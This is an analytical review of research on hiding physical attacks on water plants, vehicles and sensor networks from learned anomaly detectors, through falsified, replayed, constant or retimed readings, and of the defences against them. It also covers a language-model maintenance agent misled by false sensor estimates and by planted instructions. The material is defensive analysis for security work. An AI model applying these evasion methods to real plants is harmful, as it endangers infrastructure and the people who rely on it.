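In 2020, two groups tested whether an attacker with access to only a few sensors could hide a physical attack from a learned detector. Erba and colleagues attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It was trained only on normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector averages the squared errors across all signals and raises an alarm when the average stays too high for a set period.

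The detector was tested on recordings from WADI, a small water distribution system in Singapore built for experiments. The recordings contain 82 signals, sampled once a second, and cover 14 days of normal operation and two days that included 15 attacks. When the attacks were not concealed, the detector's recall was 0.68, and it wrongly flagged 1% of normal readings.

The white-box attacker finds the signal with the largest error, tries other values from that signal's normal range and keeps the one that reduces the overall error most. The attacker repeats this until the error falls below the threshold or time runs out. When the attacker changed only four of the 82 signals, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.12. The researchers had picked those four because an unrestricted attack changed them most often. An attacker limited to the sensors of a single controller also reduced recall to 0.12.

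A black-box attacker can record normal traffic and train a separate autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. With four signals, this reduced the detector's recall to 0.27 without any trial queries.

Replaying old readings worked well only when the attacker controlled nearly all the signals. In a simulated water network with 43 signals, replaying all of them reduced the detector's recall from 0.60 to zero, but replaying 25 raised it to 0.94, because the old values contradicted the current ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails below about 95% of the signals. Their WADI results fit this pattern less closely. Replaying 30 signals raised recall to 0.89, but replaying 70 reduced it to 0.55, and replaying four well-chosen signals reduced it to 0.44.

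The researchers also ran the attack live on WADI, manipulating the plant's equipment five times, for between one and 22 minutes. The detector noticed four of the five manipulations without concealment and none with it. However, the attacker could change every sensor's readings, and the researchers simulated the substitution instead of intercepting readings on the network. The live test therefore shows that a computer can calculate suitable values within the 10 seconds between readings. The result for four sensors comes from stored data.

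During seven hours of normal operation before the live test, the detector raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes. At that rate, operators would see about seven a day. Even the 1% false-alarm rate on the stored data is high for a plant that is rarely attacked. If attackers struck for one hour a year, the detector would correctly flag about 2,400 seconds and wrongly flag about 315,000, so less than 1% of the flagged seconds would belong to an attack. On the WADI recordings, 77% of the flagged seconds belonged to attacks, but only because researchers had packed 15 attacks into two days.

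Zizzo and colleagues studied a detector that predicts the next reading of each signal and adds up its prediction errors over the last ten readings. It raises an alarm if the total for any signal is too high. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and a model that predicted the plant's behavior, except for sensor noise. When the detector monitored 12 continuous sensors, it caught 24 of 34 physical attacks, but the attacker could hide 23 of those 24 by controlling an average of 2.87 sensors. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, the attacker hid 27 of 29.

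One attack method sends the detector's prediction back to it as the next reading, which reduces the residual to zero on every signal the attacker controls. This requires a copy of the detector but no model of the plant. Another method adjusts the whole false sequence to keep the residuals low on the other signals as well. In one attack that drained a tank, four sensors had raised alarms, and the attacker silenced all four by changing only the tank's level reading. The detector uses the level to help predict the flows, so a suitable false level moved the predicted flow closer to the real one.

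The attacker needed to compromise more sensors when the physical attack had spread more widely through the plant. Attacks that showed up on six or more signals required an average of 5.63 compromised sensors, and the others required 1.4. Replay was much less efficient and needed an average of 10.26 signals instead of 3.74, with pumps and valves included.

Whether an attack stayed hidden also depended on how well the attacker knew the detector. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector of the same design on the same data, it missed only 18 of the 23 attacks that had evaded the first. When the detectors also monitored pumps and valves, the second missed only 15 of 27. The attacks kept the residuals only slightly below the alarm threshold, so a small difference between detectors could expose them.

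The first detector had a recall of 0.821 and an F1 score of 0.872, which imply that about 7% of the readings it flagged were normal. Zizzo and colleagues removed the periods after each attack when the plant was still settling. In a working plant, such periods would cause more false alarms or force operators to raise the thresholds, which would make attacks easier to conceal.

### Why constant readings defeated some detectors

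Erba and Tippenhauer tried a much cruder attack than either of these. They replaced each falsified sensor's readings with a constant, the sensor's long-term average, and tested this against four published detectors. The attacker needed only a recording of normal operation, with no model of the plant or the detector.

| What the detector examines | Recall on the original attacks | Recall with constant readings | False-positive rate on the original data |
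|---|---|---|---|
| The recent pattern of one tank-level sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Rules that link 43 signals | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| One pressure sensor, predicted from its own past, with CUSUM | 0.28 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Three sensors, each at two moments 100 steps apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The result for CUSUM differs from the tank example, where a flat level set off the alarm after 50 seconds, because the two detectors base their predictions on different data. At the tank, the detector expects the level to rise because the flow meters still show more water entering than leaving. The detector in the table predicts a pressure only from earlier readings of that same pressure. After a run of identical readings near the average, it predicts another one, so the residual almost disappears and CUSUM accumulates almost nothing.

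The detector that examines the tank level's recent pattern failed for a similar reason. It checks whether the latest readings are close to the centre of the normal data, so a flat line at the average passed. Random values with the usual average and spread also passed, although no real tank could produce them.

Falsifying four of the 43 signals reduced the rule-based detector's recall to 0.0137, although the detector compares sensors and so should have noticed. Many of its rules apply only when something happens, such as a pump switching on, so the detector does not apply them when nothing appears to change.

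The detector in the last row compares three sensors with each other and with their values 100 steps earlier, so it caught constant readings. Erba and Tippenhauer then removed parts of the detector to see which ones mattered. Without the comparison over time, constant readings at the sensors' median values reduced recall from 0.99 to zero. Without the comparison between sensors, all their attacks succeeded. Even the complete detector missed a replay of all three sensors, because a full recording of normal operation is consistent both between sensors and over time. When the attacker could replay only two of the three, recall was 0.77.

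The detector that Zizzo and colleagues attacked predicts each signal from all the others, so a constant water level still triggered an alarm. An attack's success against one detector is therefore little evidence that it would defeat another, unless both test the same kinds of consistency.

The comparison has weaknesses. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results. The detector that resisted their attacks monitored only three sensors, and its data came from a simulator. The CUSUM detector monitored one sensor and caught only 28% of the original attack readings, so an attacker had few detections to avoid.

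Erba and Tippenhauer expect a person to notice the false readings. An operator who knows that the tank fills and empties every day would probably question a level that stayed at exactly 900 millimetres all morning. A simple limit on the rate of change would also catch the initial jump to the average, unless the attacker waited until the true level was close to that average. But a constant value can look right in a process that normally holds steady, as the frozen rotor speeds did at Natanz.

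### Detectors that enforce conservation laws

Since then, researchers have built physical laws into learned detectors so an attacker cannot evade them just by imitating common patterns. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this reduces the damage an attacker can do.

The study used six years of hourly data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. The counters cover only 1.18% of the city's street segments, and a model estimates the number of people on the rest. The conservation law is that everyone who walks into a junction also leaves it, apart from people who enter or leave buildings, stations and car parks. The detector adds violations of this law to the usual residuals between predicted and reported counts. It adjusts its threshold as pedestrian traffic changes. In the test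 period, it wrongly flagged 1.1% of normal hours, about one every four days.

The researchers then searched for the false counts that would most distort the estimated flows without raising an alarm, assuming the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked. An attacker who controlled one counter could distort the flows by 9.4% when the detector ignored the conservation law, but by only 4.3% when it enforced the law, a reduction of 54%. With 20 counters, about a third of the total, the distortion was 62.8% without the law, and enforcing the law reduced it by only 19%. Enforcement helped less against 20 counters because an attacker with many counters can invent a stream of pedestrians whose entries and exits balance at each junction.

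To check that the law itself made the difference, they replaced the street map with a network that linked nearby places regardless of the streets between them. The detector still caught most simple attacks, but the reduction in damage fell to 9%, compared with 39% for the real map with the same number of counters. Learning that neighbouring sensors usually behave alike therefore gives much less protection than a rule about where people can walk.

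They also compared how long different detectors took to detect an attack on five counters, with every detector set to a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. CUSUM typically failed to detect the optimised attack within a week, as did the researchers' own detector with the conservation law switched off. With the law switched on, their detector took 64 hours. That might be soon enough to protect a planning statistic, but it would be far too late for a tank that can overflow within an hour.

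Slow changes remained hard to detect. The researchers call a false trend that builds up over 30 days effectively invisible to every method within a week, but in their table the new detector missed only 26% of such attacks and had a median detection time of 79 hours. All the attacks were added to archived data, and the search for the worst attack may have missed more damaging ones, so the actual protection could be weaker than reported.

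Other researchers have built attacks that obey physical laws from the start. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues report that Albustami and Taha showed that false readings consistent with the conservation of water can go unnoticed for long periods in a water network, even if the attacker knows only the area around the targeted sensors. Other recent methods search only among changes that fit the relations between channels, because detectors reject perturbations that ignore those relations.

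At the tank, a conservation check that kept a running balance would catch both the flat level and the slow under-reporting. It would miss the thief who adds 0.3 litres a second to the outlet-flow reading, because the three readings would still agree. A second flow meter further down the pipe would reveal this theft, because it would record less water than the outlet meter. A conservation check is useful only if it compares the false reading with a measurement the attacker cannot change.

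### Detecting the perturbation itself

Some researchers try to detect adversarial perturbations without a model of the plant. In 2020, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues noticed that standard attacks make a series more irregular. They measured this irregularity and trained a simple classifier on it to separate altered series from clean ones, which was over 90% accurate on several datasets.

*Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 55 archive datasets with three kinds of neural network. The detector's average accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.88 for the fast gradient sign method and between 0.78 and 0.87 for the basic iterative method, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The main sign of an attack was jitter in the flat parts of a series, where even a small change stands out.

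They then designed an attack to avoid leaving these traces. It allows larger changes where the series already varies a lot and smaller ones where it varies little. It alters only the stretches that most affect the classifier, and in one example it changed five points in the series. Against this attack, the detector's average accuracy fell to between 0.61 and 0.64.

In a harder test, Kim and colleagues trained the detector on examples of both the new and old attacks, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled both the detector and the classifier. The new attack succeeded in 41% to 53% of cases on average, depending on the network, compared with 6% to 16% for the older methods. The defender's advantage therefore depended largely on the attacker not preparing for the detector.

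The study reports accuracy without a separate false-alarm rate, so its results are hard to apply to a plant. An accuracy of 0.88 means 12% of the answers were wrong. If the detector made that many mistakes on clean data, it would wrongly flag 432 of the 3,600 windows that the tank's classifier processes in an hour. Even the detector that worked against older attacks might be unusable as an alarm.

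The new attack might also work less well at the tank than on archive data. It limits how much it changes each stretch of a series by comparing that stretch with the most variable one. When a tank fills steadily, every stretch varies by the same amount, so the method would allow the maximum change everywhere. This could produce jumps that a rate limit or a comparison with the flow meters would catch. Kim and colleagues did not design the attack for series in which several sensors have to agree.

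The detectors that Mustafa and colleagues trained on adversarial samples reached 95% accuracy, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 88%, because 88% of the test readings were normal. The 5% error rate amounts to about 22,500 readings. If all of them were missed attacks, the detectors would have caught only 58% of attack readings, and if all were false alarms, they would have wrongly flagged 5.7% of normal readings. The adversarial samples also came from the same attack recordings used for testing, so the detectors had already been trained on altered versions of those attacks.

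### What operators can add

An operator can check a falsified sensor against evidence that doesn't pass through it. Crews in the Black Sea did so by looking out of the window, and someone at the tank can read the gauge on its side. Such checks can expose an attack that passes every automatic test, but people make them only when they have a reason to look. If a worker reads the gauge once per eight-hour shift, an attacker who hides a rise of 720 millimetres an hour has plenty of time to overflow the tank.

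False alarms affect how operators respond to real ones. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested their adaptive detector on pedestrian counts from the pandemic, which fell by about 90% without any attack. In the first month it flagged 42% of hours, while a detector with a fixed threshold flagged 83%. The adaptive detector returned to normal within 19 days, but the fixed one never did. Plants also go through sudden changes, such as a new pump or a different production schedule, and staff who have just spent three weeks dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

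If a detector's threshold adapts to new conditions, an attacker who changes the readings slowly enough might shift it until the false readings count as normal. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues assume that no attacker has altered the data used to set the threshold, and they call this assumption the weakest part of their method. The tank's operators could reduce the risk by checking the level by hand before they let the software recalibrate.

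## Whether a wrong label changes what the system does

A wrong label does no harm until a person or machine acts on it. The amount of harm then depends on what the classifier is used for, which safeguards do not rely on it, and whether the false readings also reach the controller.

### Four jobs for a classifier

The tank's classifier could do any of four jobs, and the same mistake would have a different cost in each.

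| Job | If it labels a real leak normal | If it labels a sound tank leaking | What can still correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise an operator | The operator has no reason to look | The operator considers stopping the inflow | The gauge on the side of the tank |
| Raise an alarm | Nobody comes | A crew makes a wasted trip | Routine rounds |
| Schedule maintenance | The leak runs until the next planned visit | A fitter comes to replace a sound valve | The fitter, who can check the valve first |
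| Stop the pump directly | The pump keeps filling a leaking tank | The supply stops | A worker who restarts the pump by hand |

An operator reads the scores from CERN's crystal-alignment network before choosing an angle. Maintenance software works more slowly. The tank's classifier produces 86,400 labels a day, so if the software orders a repair only when most of a day's labels are "leak", one wrong label has no effect. A classifier that stops the pump directly leaves the least time for correction. One wrong label stops the flow for a second if the pump restarts at the next normal label, but cuts off the plant's supply until a technician arrives if the pump needs a manual reset.

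A safeguard is independent only if it does not rely on the falsified reading. A float switch near the top of a tank, wired straight to the inlet valve, would close the valve whatever the level sensor reported. On a pressure vessel, the pressure itself pushes the relief valve open. The rules that engineers program into controllers often lack this independence. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the 23 rules for the Secure Water Treatment test plant, including one that requires both outlet pumps to be off within two seconds once the first tank's level falls to 250 millimetres. That rule would not trigger if an attacker reported a level of 600 millimetres while the tank ran dry.

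Physical safeguards also cover only some consequences. The float switch prevents an overflow, but it would not detect the water theft, because missing water is not dangerous. It can't prevent a needless shutdown either, because it can only shut the inlet. Attackers with enough access can also disable safeguards, as they did with shutdown and alarm functions in the 2026 US campaign.

### False readings that reach the controller

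If an attacker's false readings reach only the monitor, causing damage also requires another action, such as opening a valve, or a person who reacts to a false alarm. False readings that reach the controller can cause damage by themselves, and the classifier then matters only because it might detect the attack.

An attacker with access to the links to both the controller and the supervisory system can send different values to each. In one scenario from a simulated water network, the attacker reports a low tank level to the controller, which keeps a valve open until the tank overflows. The attacker also sends the supervisory system old recordings of a normal level. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, describe this scenario but consider a weaker attacker more realistic. The weaker attacker falsifies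 the sensor's signal before it reaches the controller, so the controller and the detector receive the same numbers.

According to Zizzo and colleagues, Kravchik and Shabtai found no effective attack. Kravchik and Shabtai gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and started from recorded attacks on Secure Water Treatment. In one of these, a false reading of a high water level makes a pump drain a tank too far. They then tried to modify the false readings so that the detector would accept them and the pump would still drain the tank.

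The search succeeded when the detector monitored only that one level sensor. When the researchers added one more signal, the search still produced readings that the detector accepted, but they no longer caused the tank to run low. Autoencoders gave the same result. For another recorded attack, on a flow sensor, the search failed even against a detector that monitored one signal. When the researchers also limited the size of the changes, the search failed every time. "No effective attack" is a fair summary for detectors that compare signals, but not for every detector in the study.

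The tank example shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose the walls are 2,000 millimetres high and the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 1,800. To cause an overflow, the attacker must make the reported level at least 200 millimetres too low, but the running water balance described earlier would raise an alarm at an error of 150. If the attacker stayed below that limit, the inlet would close by the time the water reached 1,950 millimetres, and the tank would not overflow.

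The conflict disappears if the detector tolerates small errors at each step. The slow under-reporting that the CUSUM test missed adds up to an error of 200 millimetres in under 17 minutes. The water rises by 500 millimetres in that time, so an attacker who starts before the level reaches 1,500 millimetres can make the tank overflow without triggering an alarm.

Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that they tested only the attacks in their recordings and relied on a model to predict how the plant would respond. Where their search failed, a better one might have succeeded. Zizzo and colleagues later found that ordinary search steps often backfire against detectors that predict the next reading. The detector uses each false reading to make later predictions and also compares it with its previous prediction, so a change that improves one match can worsen the other.

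### Later attacks under the same constraint

*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample from a simulated chemical reactor. The attacker falsifies the level signal on its way to the controller, with an error that grows slowly. The controller responds by raising the real level, and the reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins. A standard residual test raises no alarm before the level passes the safety limit. The same false readings can therefore mislead the controller and evade the detector, but the detector here was a statistical test based on a model of the reactor. Azzam and colleagues note that some learned detectors might have caught the attack.

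Jia and colleagues attacked learned detectors on Secure Water Treatment and WADI. Their attacker is an insider who can alter data between the sensors and the controllers, knows the neural detector completely, and can see only whether the programmed rules accept the data. The attacker adds noise to hide an existing attack from the neural network, then searches for combinations of pump and valve states that satisfy the rules. This cut the detectors' accuracy by more than 50% on average.

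Too much noise can cancel the physical attack it is meant to hide, so Jia and colleagues relabelled the data after adding the noise. They counted an attack as still under way if the values fell outside the operators' accepted ranges, for example if the level in the first tank was above 1,100 millimetres. This is weaker evidence than measuring the water in the tank would be.

An attacker who can also change commands has more freedom. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) places the attacker between the plant and the controller, where it controls traffic in both directions. The attacker starts with no model of either, learns from intercepted data how they respond to each other, and steers the plant along a chosen path while keeping the reported readings normal. At the tank, this would mean opening the inlet further than the controller ordered and subtracting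 the extra water from the reported level. The method assumes that the plant responds in proportion to its inputs, which is a reasonable approximation only near its usual operating point.

*Baiting AI* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, to choose the timing of slow attacks on a small liquid-mixing plant with a real industrial controller. The attacks reduced the recall of neural detectors by up to about 99.95%. That figure measures how well the attacks evaded detection, not how badly they spoiled the mixture.

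### Small errors that push a vehicle off course

*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurements of physical effect. The attacker records normal traffic on a vehicle's internal network and uses it to train a neural network to produce false readings, without a model of the vehicle or the detector. The controller and the detector receive the same false readings.

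Their mathematics explains why some systems are easier to push off course than others. In simplified form, let e be the error that the attack has built up in the controller's estimate, and b the small amount that it adds at each step:

e(k + 1) = λ · e(k) + b

If λ is 0.9 and b is 1 millimetre, the error levels off at 10 millimetres, because the system keeps correcting part of it. If λ is 1, the error grows by a millimetre at every step without limit, although each step looks harmless. The tank has a λ of 1 as long as its outflow does not depend on its level, because extra water stays in it. A car's position across the road also has a λ of 1, because only the controller can bring the car back to its lane, and the controller is receiving false values.

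In a simulation of a small electric car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, the attacker falsified readings from the sensor that measures sideways position. The car was meant to stay within 0.9 metres of its path, but it strayed by up to 2.51 metres and spent 3.37 seconds outside the limit. The residual test raised alarms on 0.7% of readings during the attack, compared with 0.9% in normal driving.

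ud din and colleagues also tested five learned detectors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, and describe the attack as evading all of them. Two detectors that watch only the falsified channel flagged 0.1% of attack samples. The other three compare channels, and they flagged between 22.7% and 27.9%. The simulation takes 1,000 readings a second, so if those rates held for the 3.37 seconds outside the corridor, the three detectors would have raised between about 765 and 940 alarms, where normal driving would produce about 34. A monitor that counted alarms over a second or two would probably have noticed. Whether it could have acted before the car left its lane is a separate question.

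A second test used a real vehicle network and real-time hardware connected to a computer model of a truck under cruise control. Near the end of a 1,000-second drive over gentle hills, the truck's speed differed from normal by 7.7 kilometres an hour, and the residual almost always stayed within its threshold. The researchers also generated false readings from recordings of a real truck, but no vehicle responded to them. The evidence for physical harm therefore comes from a simulated car and a simulated truck. A driver watching the road would see a car drift by 2.5 metres, but might miss a small change of speed, especially if the dashboard showed the false value.

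### Several wrong labels in a row

Engineers often make a system wait for several matching labels before it acts, so that a single wrong label does no harm. Suppose the tank's pump stops only after five leak labels in a row, and an attack flips each window's label with probability 0.8. If the windows were independent, the chance of flipping all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

The five windows are far from independent. Successive windows share 59 of their 60 readings, and the first and fifth share 56. If the five labels always flip together or not at all, the chance of five wrong labels in a row is 0.8. If the attack fails on every fifth window, it still flips 80% of the labels but never five in a row, so the chance is zero. An 80% success rate on separate windows is therefore compatible with any chance from zero to 0.8.

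Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's aim. A saboteur who wants to stop the pump needs only one run of five false leak labels and can keep trying. A thief who wants to hide a real leak has to prevent every run of five correct ones. To compare them, suppose a window's label flips with probability 0.95 after a successful flip and 0.2 after a failed one. The attack still flips 80% of the labels, but successes and failures now come in clusters.

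| | Independent windows | Clustered successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that five given windows all flip | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Average wait before a saboteur stops the pump | 10 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Average time before a real leak stops the pump | 65 minutes | 56 seconds |

The five-label rule therefore delays this saboteur by only a few seconds. It can even help the thief. If a single leak label stopped the pump, a thief whose failures were independent would last five seconds on average, and the rule extends that to more than an hour. Most of that advantage disappears when failures cluster, because one failure tends to be followed by several more.

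An attack's success rate on separate windows is therefore weak evidence of its consequences. Researchers would need to report how long its successes and failures last, and the adversarial sequence at CERN is a first step towards that.

### False readings and maintenance orders

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) traces how false sensor readings affect maintenance decisions. In its system, a neural network estimates how many more operating cycles an aircraft engine will last, and a language-model agent uses the estimate to choose immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. The network predicts a number instead of a class, but thresholds at 25 and 60 cycles turn that number into the three choices. The main tests used simulated data from 100 engines, and the study did not include maintenance on real machines.

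A single perturbation, computed in advance and added to every window, moved the estimates by 65.3 cycles on average, enough to indicate immediate maintenance for 70.2% of healthy windows. The effect on the agent depended on its instructions. When these included the decision rule, the attack led to a harmful order in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Without the rule, the attack led to no harmful orders because the agent ignored the estimates. It gave the same answer to all 300 unaltered queries, which made it useless even without an attack.

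One of the two safeguards, used alone, raised the sensor attack's success rate from 54% to 88%. It compares the agent's order with the order that the estimate justifies. This works well against false instructions planted in a maintenance manual, but in a sensor attack the safeguard relies on the same false estimate as the agent. In 102 of 300 attacked queries, the agent had cautiously chosen an inspection, and the safeguard rejected that choice in favour of immediate maintenance.

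The other safeguard compares each estimate with the engine's own history. An engine's remaining life cannot rise, and it cannot fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. With both safeguards, the success rate was 12%. When an attacker knew the limits and had one attempt, 4.6% of healthy windows were open to a false order with the history check, compared with 52.9% with a fixed range limit. But an attacker who moved the estimate a little at a time still reached 63.8%, because each accepted false estimate became part of the history for the next comparison.

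Overlapping windows can also make the history check raise more false alarms than intended. Successive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles. The researchers set one version of the check to refer 5% of normal windows to a person, treating the windows as independent, but it referred 14%. A rejected estimate stays out of the history, so the check compares the next estimate with an outdated history and may reject it too. The researchers corrected this by setting the threshold on whole engine histories.

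Arunkumar and colleagues assume that unnecessary maintenance costs $200 and a missed failure costs $50,000, or 250 times as much. In their tests, the attack could typically lower an estimate by 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8, which made unnecessary maintenance much easier to cause than a missed failure. This difference may not hold for other networks. Even in these tests, a patient attacker suppressed needed maintenance at a rate of 22.1%, whichever safeguard was in place.

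Referring doubtful cases to a person gives attackers another target. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could force the system to refer 96.1% of queries to the maintenance planners. No wrong order would go out, but the planners would do the agent's work, at an assumed cost of $45 per case.

### From one wrong label to a chosen state

When a system makes a series of decisions, the easiest label to falsify may not be the most useful one to an attacker. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, November 2026) proposes a way to calculate which errors lead to the outcome an attacker wants. The paper describes work in progress and reports no field tests.

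They treat the system as a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. A self-driving car might be keeping its lane, slowing, passing, parking or stopped. In each state s, the attacker can force an action a with probability α(s, a). If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. The chance of moving from s to a new state s′ is then

α(s, a) · [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α(s, a)) · P(s′ | s),

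where P(s′ | s) is the chance of that move without an attack. Standard methods for planning under uncertainty can then find the best action to force in every state.

An attacker who wants the car to stop may need only a false obstacle if the car is programmed to slow down for obstacles. A car programmed to pass them will drive around it, so the attacker would have to make several lanes look blocked. The best error to cause while the car is keeping its lane also depends on which later step is easier to force, even if that step uses different sensors. The paper's text reverses this relation in one place, but under its formula the better route is the one more likely to succeed.

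Suppose an attacker wants to shut off the supply at the tank. A false overflow label makes the controller drain some water, and a false leak label makes it pause the inflow. After either response, one more false label stops the pump. If that attempt fails, the tank returns to normal filling.

| Route | Chance of forcing the first label | Chance of forcing the second | Average number of attempts |
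|---|---|---|---|
| False overflow warning, then stop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| False leak label, then stop | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

The leak label is a better choice for the attacker than the overflow warning, because it leads to a state from which the pump is easy to stop. Testing the classifier on single windows would make the overflow warning look like the greater weakness, because it is easier to force.

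Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the values of α needed for the calculation. They also assume that α is the same for every input the system might receive in a given state, and that a failed attempt never causes a third, unintended action. But real attacks on classifiers often produce a wrong label other than the intended one.

Choi and colleagues want to find out whether designers could make such attacks harder by changing the state machine. At the tank, the designer could require a worker to confirm a leak before the pump stops. If that cut the chance of forcing the second label from 0.9 to 0.05, the leak route would take about 87 attempts on average. The attacker would then switch to the overflow route, which still takes 22.5 attempts, so the designer would have to protect that route too.

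## What the attack costs, and what cheaper options exist

A thief who draws 0.3 litres a second from the tank for one eight-hour night gets 8.6 cubic metres of water. If water costs $2 a cubic metre, that is worth $17, less than the price of an hour of a specialist's time. A year of drawing water at that rate day and night would yield about $18,900 worth. But if the plant relies on the CUSUM test described earlier, the thief could take 0.2 litres a second, worth $12,600 a year, without falsifying any readings, so falsifying readings would add only $6,300 a year.

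The fifth condition, choice, depends on comparisons like this one. An attacker has to weigh the gain from a computed perturbation against the resources it requires and against what a simpler method would achieve with the same access.

### What the attacker has to pay for

The table compares two ways to hide a leak by changing the level reading. The simple method keeps a running total of the reported inflow minus the reported outflow and sends that total as the level.

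| Cost | Computed perturbation | Simple false rise |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Some influence over the level signal | Full control of the level signal |
| Knowledge of the model | The classifier and its preprocessing, or a good copy | None |
| Knowledge of the process | Enough to avoid obvious conflicts with the flows | The two flow readings and the area of the tank's base |
| Queries | Possibly hundreds, if the thief has no copy to practise on | None |
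| Preparation time | Building a copy, searching for a perturbation and testing it | Writing a few lines of code |
| Equipment | A computer, plus a transmitter if the thief works from a distance | A computer |
| Risk of exposure | Grows with every live trial and every day on the network | Grows with every day on the network |

Only a thief with limited control of the readings has a reason to pay for a perturbation.

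An attacker's knowledge of the model can also go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023, revised 2026) tested this in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, using classifiers that label network traffic instead of sensor readings. They retrained three classifiers every day and gave the attacker complete knowledge of one day's version. Attacks on that version cut its accuracy sharply, but all three classifiers stayed above 90% accuracy when attacks based on the same knowledge were used against the next day's version.

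The training data in this experiment changed from day to day, whereas a tank that fills and empties on a fixed schedule produces nearly the same data every week. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector on unchanged data, and it still missed most of the attacks that had evaded the first. Retraining may therefore protect a steady plant less well than a busy office network.

### Why queries cost more at a plant

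Queries to a public web service take little effort, and a failed one usually has no consequences. At the tank, each trial means falsifying the live level signal, which may set off the alarm that the thief wants to avoid. If each trial had an independent 1% chance of making the staff investigate, 100 trials would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once, and 500 trials a 99% chance. The trials would also be slow, because successive windows share most of their readings. A clean test of a new pattern takes a full minute, so 1,000 tests take almost 17 hours.

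The thief might not even see the results. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls a machine-learning system "invisible" if ordinary users can't tell whether it reacted, when or why. The tank's labels go to the control room, and if a repair crew arrives two days later, the thief learns very little about which window raised the alarm. An intruder could look for indirect signs, such as the detector's response time or processor load, but elShehaby and Matrawy point out that these also vary with ordinary network traffic and that collecting them requires staying on the network for a long time.

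They also ask why an attacker with enough control to read the detector's outputs would use gradients when trial and error would work. But trial and error can also exploit a flaw in the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one, but otherwise follows the same strategy as the paper's gradient attack.

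For a plant, where the search takes place matters more. Attackers in the 2026 US campaign copied project files from controllers. If a stolen file contained the classifier, an attacker could run every trial on their own computer without setting off alarms at the plant.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access in their systems. The most common answer, given by 32.8%, was that outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% said outsiders had no access. A system open to a black-box attack was described by 34.6% of respondents, and one open to a white-box attack by 4.1%.

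Systems also allow a different number of queries than published attacks need, though about a fifth of respondents did not answer the question about queries.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published black-box attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
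| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |

An attack that needs 100 queries would be possible against about 29% of the surveyed systems, including those with higher query limits. Most respondents worked outside heavy industry, in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity, and the survey covers only the access that companies grant openly. An industrial plant probably grants less, but an intruder would not be limited to the access it grants.

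In a talk on *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) listed reasons that practitioners had given in an earlier survey for considering evasion irrelevant. Some relied on access controls, some saw no relevance to their use of AI, and some doubted that an attacker existed. These reasons correspond to access, consequence and choice.

### An attack that changes only the timing of messages

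An attacker can avoid querying the classifier by exploiting a predictable step in the preprocessing. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) introduces one such method, the Phantom State Attack, which targets classifiers that look for intrusions in industrial network traffic. These classifiers group messages into two-second windows and calculate five numbers for each, including the message count and the average gap between messages.

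Suppose an intruder's program sends messages at 0.3, 0.8, 1.9 and 2.5 seconds. The first window contains three messages and the next contains one. If the intruder delays the third message by 0.11 seconds, each window contains two, which changes the classifier's input without changing the content of the messages. The intruder alters only their own traffic, and shifts each message by less than the normal variation in the gaps between messages. They need to know roughly when each window begins and how long it lasts.

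Ennaji and colleagues tested the attack against three types of classifier, using recordings of 14 kinds of malicious traffic from two collections. They counted the windows that the classifier detected before the attack but not after it. The results below are for the largest permitted shift, one second.

| Malicious traffic | Share of detected windows hidden, depending on the classifier |
|---|---|
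| Flooding by many computers, first collection | 0% to 0.01% |
| Ransomware, first collection | 6% to 41% |
| Backdoor program, first collection | 17% to 23% |
| Slow overloading by many computers, second collection | 85% to 96% |

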